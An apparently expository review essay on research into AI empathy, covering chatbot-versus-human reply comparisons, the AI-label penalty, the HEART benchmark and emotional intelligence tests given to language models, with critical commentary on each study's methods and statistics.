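If customers reject a chatbot's empathy because they think it is fake, a company might try to convince them that something real lies behind it. Two experiments with online shoppers in mainland China tested this in 2026. Participants imagined that a 369-yuan item they needed for an important occasion had not shipped three days after they ordered it. They then saw screenshots of an AI agent's reply. Both versions of the reply gave the procedure for speeding up the order, and one also expressed sympathy for the customer's anxiety and disappointment and included heart and rose emojis.

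In the first experiment, with 213 participants, the sympathetic reply made people feel less close to the company than the plain one did. Their "brand intimacy" score, which measures this closeness, was 3.87 on a seven-point scale after the sympathetic reply and 4.32 after the plain one. They also found the sympathetic reply less authentic (3.56 against 4.30).

The second experiment repeated the comparison with 355 participants and showed half of them an extra panel beneath the reply. The panel supposedly displayed the agent's internal activity, with bars for six emotions, including care, compassion and warmth, and a list of components with names such as "Empathic Attention Engine". The idea came from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine the computations inside AI models.

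| Panel | Reply | Perceived authenticity | Brand intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Plain | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Absent | Sympathetic | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Present | Plain | 4.30 | 4.95 |
| Present | Sympathetic | 4.50 | 4.56 |

Sympathy lowered perceived authenticity by 1.42 points without the panel, but with it the sympathetic reply scored 0.20 points higher than the plain one. The researchers concluded that the panel had removed the harm caused by sympathy seeming inauthentic, though they did not find a reliable benefit.

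The results for brand intimacy support a weaker conclusion. Even with the panel, the sympathetic reply scored 0.39 below the plain one, nearly as large a deficit as the 0.45 in the first experiment. The best combination for the company was the panel with the plain reply. The panel appears to solve the problem only when compared with the deficit of 1.79 among participants in the second experiment who did not see it. That deficit is about four times the one in the first experiment, although both groups saw the same screenshots and the second group noticed less difference in empathy between the replies. Because the results vary so much, the size of the backfire is uncertain.

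The panel was also a drawing. The researchers chose the values of its bars, and showed the same bars for care and compassion whether the reply was sympathetic or procedural. A panel connected to a working model might display something quite different, and customers would have no way to tell a real panel from an invented one. The invented panel raised perceived authenticity from 2.40 to 4.50 among those who read the sympathetic reply.

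## Comparisons of human and AI replies

Most of the customer experiments used scripts written by researchers, so they show little about how a model's own replies compare with a person's. Another line of research uses two designs to compare replies that models produced with replies from doctors, crisis-line volunteers or members of the public.

In a blind comparison, readers see a message from someone in difficulty and rate a human reply and a model's reply without knowing who wrote which, so any difference in the ratings must come from the words. A labelled comparison measures the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote a reply. Researchers keep the words the same but tell some readers that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. For the woman whose mother died while she was on the phone, a blind comparison would test whether the chatbot's condolences read better than a friend's,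 and a labelled comparison would test whether the chatbot's condolences lose value once she knows that software composed them.

### Blind comparisons

The largest body of blind evidence comes from medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, *British Medical Bulletin*, October 2025) is a meta-analysis that covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, all comparing chatbots with health professionals on real patients' questions. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The reviewers could pool figures from 13 studies (not quite the same 13), which gave a standardized mean difference of 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This statistic divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. At 0.87, a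 randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time.

Individual results range from −0.99 for questions to dermatologists, where the humans scored higher, to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints. The best-known study, from 2023, used 195 questions from a public forum where doctors answer strangers for free. Clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, but only 4.6% of the doctors'. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records in only two of the 15 studies. One was the dermatology study, and in the other the model scored higher by 0.48, well below the pooled figure. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that doctors do better when they know whom they are writing to.

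The measurements were also crude. Most studies asked raters a single question about empathy, and 14 of the 15 used an unvalidated scale. (*AI is beating doctors at empathy*, which one of the reviewers wrote (Howick, 2025), wrongly describes the tools as validated.) The one study with a validated scale found a difference of only 0.15, on four common patient emails. All the raters were observers, including doctors, students and patients standing in for the real ones. Every study in the pooled analysis used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. In a newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, most of the eight studies of empathy also favoured the models. The two reviews share some studies, so their findings are only partly independent.

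A doctor answering a forum post may not be trying to comfort anyone. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with stronger human competitors. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones, and collected replies from people and from a version of GPT-4. The human replies came from the five most compassionate writers in a group of ten for the first two experiments, and from five Toronto crisis-line volunteers for the other two. In total, 556 online participants rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale.

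In the first experiment, 54 blind raters gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 and the selected writers' replies 3.50, a standardized difference of 0.73. Blind raters also scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than those of the crisis-line volunteers, and preferred them 74% of the time. GPT-4's lead was wider for painful experiences than for happy ones.

Each of these comparisons used replies from five human writers. Recruiting more raters gives a more precise estimate for those five people, but not for crisis-line volunteers in general. The task was also unfamiliar to the volunteers, who normally talk to callers by telephone and here had to write a single message to a fictional person. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs, which suggests that the task made little use of the volunteers' training.

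Even so, nearly all results favour AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review *AI-Generated Empathy* found 19 effect sizes, all in favour of AI, with a pooled value of 0.54. This is a moderate advantage, meaning that the model's reply would win about 65% of random pairings with a human's. In the paper's own blind comparison, three models answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support and beat paid writers with a background in psychology by 0.37 to 0.45.

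### What the label changes

The AI penalty is the fall in ratings when people learn or believe that an AI wrote a reply. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, measured it in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing an answer. Every reply came from a model, but participants who thought a person had written it rated it as more empathetic, by a standardized difference of 0.34. Across the nine studies, replies labeled as human also left people with more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The penalty appeared with short and long replies, and with different delays and models. Participants who came to suspect that their human partner had used AI also gave lower ratings.

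Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project with 272 participants and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The penalty for the AI label was 0.47, so it had not faded as models improved. Both groups rated the replies highly, averaging about 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label. The label clearly affected how much people felt that the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. It had a smaller effect, not statistically significant, on how well they felt understood.

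These studies show that readers value a model's reply more when they believe a person wrote it. Because a model wrote every reply, the studies cannot show that people write better ones. Readers also act on their preference for human replies. *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the evidence as "two dueling effects and a paradox". The paradox is that people still choose human empathy when they have rated AI's more highly or must wait for a person. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

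Outside a laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so the two effects operate together. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured the combined result by telling some participants truthfully who had written each reply. GPT-4's lead fell by a little over half, from 0.65 points to 0.27 over the selected writers and from 0.83 to 0.38 over the crisis-line volunteers. In an earlier experiment with Microsoft's Bing Chat, the people who had described their own troubles rated the replies. There the two effects cancelled out, and people given truthful labels felt equally heard by the chatbot and by a person.

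The clearest way to separate the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who readers are told wrote it is to vary the two independently, so that some people read human writing labelled as AI and others read AI writing labelled as human. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used this design with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In experiments with 641 and 500 participants, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for overall quality (by 0.41 and 0.53 standard deviations) and for detecting the friend's emotional state (by 0.50 and 0.68). Participants also rated GPT-4 higher for seeming motivated to engage with the friend. Neither GPT-4 nor the human writers scored reliably higher for seeming to share the friend's emotions.

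The labels mattered less. They had no significant effect in the first experiment, but in the second, which displayed them more prominently, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality and shared emotion. Festor and colleagues see only limited evidence of a penalty. Their data fit a small penalty better than none, because in the first experiment both human and AI texts averaged lower on all four measures when labelled as AI rather than human. They also set a strict threshold for significance (p < .01), and two more label effects in the second experiment narrowly missed it. Another likely reason their results differ from those of Rubin and colleagues is that these participants were judging advice meant for somebody else, and who wrote a reply probably matters more to a person who has just confided in the writer.

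### HEART: people and 16 models on the same dialogues

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and researchers at three American universities, tests 16 models, most of them released in 2025, on 300 dialogues adapted from a collection called ESConv. In the ESConv conversations, one crowd worker described a stressful situation and another, with brief training, offered support. Each dialogue stops after the person seeking help has revealed distress or asked what to do, and the task is to write the next reply. The benchmark therefore tests a single reply in the context of a conversation, not the ability to sustain one.

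Twelve people, some of them clinicians, wrote the human replies, three for each dialogue. Both people and models had to reply in one to three sentences, but their other instructions differed. The models' prompt included an instruction to acknowledge feelings, while the human writers' instructions emphasized a natural, speech-like tone and respect for boundaries. Because *HEART* scores replies partly on whether they acknowledge feelings, this difference may have given the models a small advantage.

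Human raters compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. When one reply came from a person and the other from a model, raters preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and called the remaining 17.4% a tie. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's reply 57% of the time. That figure combines strong and weak models, so the best models presumably did better.

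To turn thousands of pairwise choices into a ranking, *HEART* uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor *i* a strength, θᵢ, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on their two strengths:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Equal strengths give each side an even chance. A computer finds the strengths that best account for all the recorded wins and losses, which in *HEART* count for more when the judge thought the margin was large. The method can rank two competitors that never met, provided that they faced opponents in common. *HEART* then converts the strengths to the scale that chess players know as Elo ratings:

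Ratingᵢ = 1500 + 400 × (θᵢ − average θ) / ln 10

On this scale, the average competitor scores 1500, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a pairing. GPT-5's lead of 101.8 points over the best human implies it would win about 64% of their pairings. The method assumes each competitor has a single strength that applies to every situation, so the score cannot show that a writer is excellent at responding to grief but poor at responding to anger.

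The leaderboard has 18 entries, including two for human writing. These are some of them.

| Entry | Overall win rate (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 1611.8 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 80.1 | 1604.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 1540.9 |
| Best human | 53.0 | 1510.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 1495.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 45.2 | 1471.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.8 | 1384.6 |
| Original dataset replies | 11.2 | 1343.1 |

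The leaderboard's win rates come from model judges, which are language models used to score other models' replies, rather than from people. The source of the ratings is less clear. The paper attributes them to human annotators' choices in one passage but describes the leaderboard as a model-based evaluation in another. The ratings and win rates are hard to reconcile as summaries of the same verdicts. If GPT-5 had met every other entry equally often, its rating would imply a win rate of about 66%, not 85.9%. Model judges agreed with human raters on 78.7% of pairs, so the leaderboard is probably a fair guide to the rough order. The split of 46.8% to 35.8% is a safer measure of human opinion.

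The choice of human baseline greatly affects how AI compares with people. "Best human" appears to mean the highest-scoring of the three replies that people wrote for each dialogue. These replies won 53.0% of their comparisons and ranked above eight of the 16 models. The replies that crowd workers originally gave in ESConv won 11.2% and ranked below every model. A researcher who compared GPT-4o only with the original replies would report that the AI won easily, while one who used the best of three would report that it lost narrowly. Some of that difference may have little to do with skill, because the original supporters were in a live chat and could say more in their next message, whereas *HEART*'s writers knew that they had one reply.

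Only 20 of the 300 dialogues were adversarial, meaning that the person seeking help was hostile or rejected the help. A language model created these by rewriting that person's lines. In these dialogues, the human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. *HEART* reports that leading models outperformed the human writers on ordinary dialogues but only matched them on adversarial ones. The finding is plausible, but with 20 dialogues an even split has a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points either way, so the paper is right to call this part exploratory.

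Polaris 4.0, which ranked second, is Hippocratic AI's own model, and the paper discusses its combination of a high rating and fast responses over several paragraphs. Blinding prevented raters from knowingly favouring it, but would not offset the advantage a company gains by helping to write the scoring rubric when it knows what its own product does well. Nothing in the paper shows that this affected the result, but an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on Polaris's ranking.

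*HEART*'s ratings also correlate .70 with a general index of the models' knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, about as closely as the George Washington test did with verbal intelligence. Part of the remaining variation may reflect something specific to giving support. GPT-o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have identical scores on the general index but *HEART* ratings more than 115 points apart.

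### Thornton's averaging account

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) uses the wisdom of the crowd to explain why a system that has never lost anyone would write better condolences than most people. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the truth. If 100 people each miss by about 40 kilograms in random directions, their average will typically miss by about four, because the average error of independent guesses shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares.

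Thornton thinks a language model does something similar with the supportive messages in its training text. One person is too blunt, another changes the subject, and a third talks about himself. A prediction built from all their messages keeps what the messages have in common and, as Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science, "wears off the sharp edges". He concludes that users receive "a synthesis of human empathy" and not AI empathy.

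If he is right, models' replies should resemble one another more than people's do, and they should use the same tactics as human replies in similar proportions. The best available test is by Gueorguieva and colleagues, who identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience, and marked where each occurred in 3,265 model replies and 1,290 human ones. Most model replies follow one template. They begin by restating the person's situation and saying that the feelings make sense, then alternate advice or information with more restatement and encouragement. In the first of two studies, the template fitted 83–90% of models' replies and 40% of those by paid writers. In the second, which used newer models and new posts, it fitted 60–83% of models' replies and 6% of replies by Reddit users.

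The first prediction therefore holds, and the second holds in part. In the first study, models and paid writers used the same tactics most often, with correlations of .94 or higher. But 17% of the paid writers' replies, and 68% of the Reddit users', disclosed something similar from the writer's own life. No model did so in the first study, and the template doesn't include it. An average of what people write on Reddit would include a good deal of self-disclosure. After models learn from human text, developers train them further, and this training probably selects among human habits, removing some and strengthening others, rather than averaging them.

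The results in *HEART* are harder to explain by averaging. GPT-5 won 85.9% of its comparisons and Llama 3.1 70B won 13.8%, although both learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If averaging over a large crowd were enough to produce good replies, both models should write them. The gap must come from something else, such as model size or later training. Averaging may still explain why models avoid bad replies.

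Galton's example differs from an AI reply in another way. Everyone in his crowd guessed the weight of the same animal, but probably few people have ever replied to someone who missed a parent's death by taking a work call. A model has to combine what people have written about grief, guilt and bad timing and fit the result to this case, so "average" describes only a small part of what it does.

Thornton describes the mechanism as "mundane" and warns against crediting it with anything superhuman. This makes the models' performance less mysterious, but it isn't evidence against skill in the sense of expressed empathy. Galton's average was closer to the animal's weight than most of the guesses were, and the fact that arithmetic produced it is no reason to reject it. Human counsellors, too, learn much of what they say from other people. Thornton's account would be evidence against skill if models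 did well only on problems that many people had experienced and failed on unusual ones, where an average is a poor guide. The 20 adversarial dialogues in *HEART* suggest this pattern but are too few to establish it. A better test would measure whether the models' lead is smaller on rare troubles than on common ones.

### Length, polish and effort

AI replies may also be rated higher for reasons that have little to do with reading a situation well. They tend to be long, and a long reply looks as if more effort went into it. Howcroft and colleagues point to two medical studies in which shorter chatbot replies scored lower for empathy. In one of them, about breast reconstruction, full-length ChatGPT replies scored higher than clinicians' replies, but the brief ones did not score significantly higher.

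Length cannot fully explain why the models scored higher. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the paid writers averaged 234 words but scored lower than Llama 3.1, which averaged 147, and Qwen2.5, which averaged 166. *HEART* limited both people and models to three sentences, and when its human raters had a preference, they still chose the models more often than not.

Polish is harder to rule out as an explanation. *HEART* attributes part of the models' success to politeness, fluency and an even tone, without the hesitation and bluntness of human writing. Festor and colleagues reduced the difference in polish by selecting, from a larger collection, the texts that earlier readers had found most human, including GPT-4 texts written under instructions to sound human. GPT-4 kept its lead, so readers were probably not just rewarding a recognizable AI style, but a text can sound human and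 still be better written than most. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers could have an editor correct the human replies without adding content, then repeat the blind comparison.

Effort could affect the comparisons in two ways, one of which is that the human writers may not have tried very hard. Howick's article attributes doctors' poor showing to working conditions that, as its title puts it, have "turned doctors into robots". This may well explain the medical results, but it is a weaker explanation for the results of writers whom researchers had recruited and paid to be supportive.

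Readers also care about how much effort they think went into a reply. If a friend stays up late to answer, the recipient can take the lost sleep as evidence of caring, but a chatbot gives up nothing to reply. This would explain why the label mainly affects ratings of shared feeling and concern, as Zhao found, and has less effect on ratings of understanding, which a reader can check against the text. It would also explain why merely suspecting that a human partner had used AI lowered ratings in the studies by Rubin and colleagues, since the partner might then have spent only a few seconds on the reply.

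## Emotional and social intelligence tests with fixed answers

Ratings of a reply depend on who the raters are and what they believe about the writer. A test with fixed answers avoids this problem because its makers decide which answers are correct before anyone takes it, so they can score a person and a model the same way. Thorndike doubted that this format could measure social intelligence, and the George Washington test later supported his doubt. Psychologists have since written many fixed-answer tests about emotion, and researchers have given several to language models.

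### How an ability test works

An ability test of emotional intelligence describes a situation, offers several options and awards a point for the one that matches an answer key. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso is most likely to feel: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The key is based on appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they judge events. The theory predicts relief when something unpleasant ends, so a test-taker who chooses joy gets no point, although Alfonso might well feel joy.

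Other tests take their answer keys from experts or from consensus, meaning the answer most people in a large sample chose. A consensus key gives a model an odd advantage, because it was trained largely by predicting what people write. An expert key is only as good as the experts' judgement. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its benchmark, FACET. A best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the day before the wedding the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything. According to the key, he should advise her to postpone the ceremony if she still has serious doubts. Telling her what he saw counts as wrong, as does suggesting that she talk to the groom. Many thoughtful people would disagree with the key, but a model that disagrees loses the point.

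Early benchmarks of this kind include Social IQa (2019), which asked multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, and EmoBench (2024), which asked about the causes of emotions and the best response to emotional dilemmas. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models scored well below people on EmoBench but well above them in a study published the next year.

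### Six models and five tests

In that later study, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores came from the tests' original validation studies.

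| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone who is upset | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The likeliest emotion, or its likeliest cause | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends | The two emotions that someone felt | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
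| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Two thoughts one would have after a setback at work | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | What one would do about a colleague's emotion | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%, and every model beat the human average on every test. These models are now old, but nothing suggests that newer ones would do worse.

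The size of the models' lead is less certain because it depends on which people took the test. The human score of 0.60 for emotion understanding comes from 200 Australian undergraduates. Another group, 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney, averaged 0.71 on the same test, which would cut the lead from 18 points to 7.

The two Geneva Competence tests also put honest people at a disadvantage, because test-takers have to say what they *would* think or do. Someone who admits to brooding after criticism loses points, whereas a model has no such habit and can pick the thoughts that a textbook recommends. This may be why people scored only 0.56 on the regulation test, where guessing earns 0.50.

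The models may also have already seen the answers, since the items of three of the tests are available online. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, found that this is a real risk with personality and values questionnaires. When they blanked out the most informative word in each item, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time, although the average for 21 models was 39%. Nobody has published the same check for the emotional intelligence tests. Some indirect evidence suggests that recall was not the main cause of the high scores. The regulation items are under copyright, yet after allowing for guessing, the models did about as well on them as on the published ones.

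### Tests written by a model

A model that had only memorized answers should struggle to write good new questions. Schlegel and colleagues therefore told ChatGPT-4 which items it had got wrong, then asked it to write a new version of each test with an answer key. In a separate study, 434 people compared the resulting 105 scenarios with the originals, and 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original. Most of the close matches shared a setting, such as a nervous speaker facing an audience, but differed in the details.

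The researchers then had 467 people each take the original and ChatGPT versions of one test. Average scores were almost identical, at 0.62 on the originals and 0.63 on ChatGPT's versions, but only because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. The new emotion-management test was far too easy, with an average of 0.93 against 0.69 for the original. The new test of blended emotions was much harder, at 0.47 against 0.68, and on several of its items only a few people chose the answer marked correct. Since ChatGPT also wrote the answer key, some of those items may be wrongly keyed rather than difficult.

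People who did well on an original test tended to do well on its new version, with an average correlation of .46, so the two probably measure something in common. Scores on the new versions correlated slightly less with scores on a different emotional intelligence test (.24 against .32), though the difference could be due to chance. The new emotion-understanding test hardly worked. Its Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 when people who do well on some items also do well on the others, was only .11, while the original's was also poor at .41. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can draft items but that people still have to try them out.

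The test items ChatGPT wrote are better evidence of its knowledge about emotion than its test scores are, because it could not have copied the items from a published answer key. But they are evidence only of knowledge about typical cases. A short vignette contains little beyond the clues needed to answer it, whereas a real colleague may hide what is wrong or not know what it is.

### Questionnaires about one's own feelings

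In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) combined ability tests with a questionnaire to compare cognitive empathy with affective empathy, the sharing of emotions. They tested 11 models between June and November 2024 and concluded that large models exceeded people in cognitive empathy but fell far below them in affective empathy.

The first conclusion is partly right. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the emotion-understanding test, above the Sydney students' 0.71, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as the students. All three models also had perfect scores on Strange Stories, a theory-of-mind test about white lies and double bluffs, but the best human group in that comparison was 46 British eight-year-olds. Results on photographs of eyes varied widely, with GPT-4o recognizing 94% of the happy ones and Gemini 6%.

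The evidence on affective empathy is much weaker. It comes from the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which people rate 16 statements from "never" (0) to "always" (4). Psychology students averaged between 44 and 45 out of 64. GPT-4o scored 14, and five of the 11 models scored zero.

A zero is a strange result on this questionnaire. Half of its statements express concern for others and half express indifference. The standard scoring reverses the answers to the indifferent statements, so answering "never" to everything gives a score of 32. To score zero, a model would have to say that it never cares about others and is always indifferent to them. Williams and Rosman describe the score only as the sum of the answers. If they did not reverse the indifferent statements, a zero would mean that the model answered "never" to everything, and the models' totals could not be compared with the students'.

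Even with correct scoring, it would be unclear what the answers mean. The researchers told the models to respond as if evaluating their own emotional experiences, and a model's response to that instruction depends heavily on how its developer trained it to talk about itself. A chatbot trained to deny having feelings will score lower than one given a sentimental persona, even if the two don't differ in what they feel.

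Models can also give sensible answers about experiences they have never had. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, asked four older models to rate statements such as "Product recommendations make my shopping experience more enjoyable." The ratings mostly followed the statistical patterns expected of human respondents, with related statements getting similar ratings. A psychologist who saw only the numbers might conclude that the questionnaire was working well.

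A model's rating of itself might still reflect some internal state, even if that state is not a feeling. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this on eight models small enough to examine internally. They found patterns of internal activity that distinguished, for example, happy replies from sad ones. Then, in 100 conversations per model, they asked the model after each turn to rate its happiness from 0 to 9 and compared the rating with the strength of the pattern. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity.

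The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even in the cases with a reliable positive association, the earlier pattern explained an average of only 2% of the variation in ratings. The pattern measured just after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question changed the state by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply changed it just as much. The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. In 23 of 32 cases, a rating was more closely associated with the pattern for some other state than with its own, and ratings changed little when the question was about the user's feelings.

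The ratings had some meaning, since artificially strengthening the "happy" pattern usually raised the happiness rating. Larger models might do better, although Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement with size among the ones they tested. On present evidence, a questionnaire item about a model's feelings measures how the model describes itself when asked, not felt empathy. Those descriptions are still worth knowing about because users will hear them.

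### NICE: ranking three responses

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests social intelligence as a whole. It draws on theories of social intelligence and interviews with experts to define four categories: Norm, Interaction, Cognition and Experience. It divides these into 11 dimensions and 34 narrower abilities, or facets. Two psychologists wrote 137 items set in Chinese social life, each meant to test a single facet. Twelve other evaluators rated the items, and the writers revised any that scored below 3.5 out of 5 for clarity, relevance or neutrality.

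Each item asks for a ranking of three responses to a situation. One is the best, one is partly reasonable, and one ignores something important or oversteps a boundary. An answer earns the point only if its whole order matches the experts' order. Three responses have six possible orders, so guessing scores 0.167 on average. Someone who always recognized the best response but guessed the order of the other two would average 0.5.

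On April 29, 2026, the researchers ran the test three times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. Fourteen university-educated, Chinese-speaking adults also took it.

| Category | Dimension | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Social perception | 0.789 | 0.667 |
| Cognition | Social understanding and insight | 0.806 | 0.815 |
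| Interaction | Communication | 0.428 | 0.518 |
| Interaction | Emotional utilization | 0.956 | 0.827 |
| Interaction | Relationship management | 0.851 | 0.846 |
| Interaction | Self-consistency | 0.722 | 0.583 |
| Experience | Observational imitation | 0.639 | 0.607 |
| Experience | Adaptive learning | 0.789 | 0.685 |
| Norm | Sociocultural intelligence | 0.672 | 0.714 |
| Norm | Social responsibility | 0.900 | 0.726 |
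| Norm | Moral and ethical intelligence | 0.717 | 0.732 |
| | All items | 0.751 | 0.704 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that models are ahead overall but share a weakness in communication, which they trace to multi-turn communication, nonverbal communication and synchrony (keeping in step with the other person).

The paper overstates how certain this is. It reports p < .001 for the overall difference, from a test with 26.9 degrees of freedom. That figure depends on the number of independent test-takers, and five models and 14 people allow 17 at most. The calculation must have counted the 15 runs as 15 models, and a table in the paper gives "n=15 models". But three runs of the same model are not independent. Counting each model once gives a p-value of about .035, so the models' lead probably survives, but with much weaker support.

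The communication result is more fragile. It barely reached significance when the runs counted as 15 models. With five, a conventional 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 points in people's favour to a fraction of a point in the models'. Communication was also one of 11 dimensions, and the more comparisons researchers make, the likelier it is that one will look significant by chance. (The study by Schlegel and colleagues made the same mistake, treating 60 trials by six models as 60 test-takers, but there it hardly mattered, because every model was ahead on every test.)

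It is even harder to trace the weakness to particular facets, because the 12 communication items cover six facets, an average of two items each. Claude answered every multi-turn item correctly, while Qwen got them all wrong. On nonverbal communication, Qwen and Gemini got every item right, while Claude and GPT-5.5 got every item wrong. These look like differences between models on a few questions, not a weakness that all five share. Qi and colleagues call the findings on nonverbal communication and synchrony exploratory.

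They also argue that the failures are systematic, because 78% of the time a model got a communication item right in all three runs or wrong in all three. However, they had set the models to always choose the most probable answer. A model with that setting will usually give the same answer each time even if another was almost as probable, so the agreement between runs is little evidence of how strongly the model favored its answer.

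All five models scored lowest in communication on these items, and so did people. The evaluators had given the communication items the lowest average rating for reliability, which covered clear wording and a stable ranking of the responses. Some of the points that models and people lost may therefore reflect debatable items.

### The 180-degree bow

One nonverbal item, about how to behave when meeting someone for the first time, shows both the strength and the weakness of this kind of test. All the people and models agreed on the best response. They differed over a response that involved bowing at 180 degrees, which the answer key ranked last but Claude and GPT-5.5 ranked second in every run. When the researchers asked for explanations, GPT-5.5 described the bow as an expression of politeness, while a human participant called it an implausible breach of real-world conventions.

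The human participant is right. A 90-degree bow already brings the back level with the floor, and a 180-degree bow would put the head near the shins. Both models identified the best response, so an ordinary multiple-choice item would have missed this error. The ranking exposed it because they placed a bad response too high.

Qi and colleagues take the item as evidence that models overvalue deference. That is possible, but four of the 14 people also failed to rank the bow last, and Qwen and Gemini ranked it correctly. The error may instead come from failing to picture the movement. A reader who takes "180 degrees" as an exaggerated way of saying "very deeply" will see the guest as overly polite rather than absurd. The researchers could test these explanations by replacing the bow with an excessive courtesy that is physically possible, such as apologizing ten times for arriving on time.

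The experts' ranking also reflects one culture. Native Chinese speakers supplied the human scores, and a panel elsewhere might rank many of the responses differently. A model that disagreed with the answer key might be insensitive, or it might be following another country's manners. The tests used by Schlegel and colleagues, which came from Australia and Switzerland, could likewise mark a model wrong for following Chinese manners.

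### Choosing an answer and writing one

Despite these problems, a fixed key allows some comparisons that ratings do not. Researchers can give the same items to next year's model to see whether it has improved, or change one detail at a time in the items a model fails. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), for example, pairs items from the emotion-understanding and emotion-management tests with different user profiles. What Alfonso feels when his supervisor leaves does not depend on who is asking, so if the model's answer changes with the profile, it has made a mistake, whether or not one accepts every detail of the key.

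But a model that does well on fixed-answer questions can still rank low when it has to write its own replies. FACET, the benchmark with the wedding item, tested both skills in nine models from 2025. GPT-5 had the second-highest score on the fixed-answer questions in both Chinese and English, but its replies to people in distress ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 was in the lower half on the fixed-answer questions, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English. One message was from a woman whose husband had come home late on their anniversary without a gift. The week before, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the woman's feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

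Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the written replies using criteria that penalized length and lists, so GPT-5's low rank partly reflects those criteria. In English, GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models at helping people manage their emotions but lowest for natural expression and matching the user's tone. *HEART*, which limited every reply to three sentences, ranked GPT-5 first. GPT-5 could evidently identify what people were feeling, but how well its replies suited them depended a good deal on length and style. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this because the model only picks from replies someone else wrote.

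Tests with fixed answers also leave out timing. In the example of the woman whose mother died while she was on the phone, a test could include a question about what she feels, and guilt would be a good answer. It could not easily test whether to mention the guilt at once or let her talk about her mother first. Even in *NICE*'s items on synchrony, the test-taker ranks finished responses to a situation described in advance.

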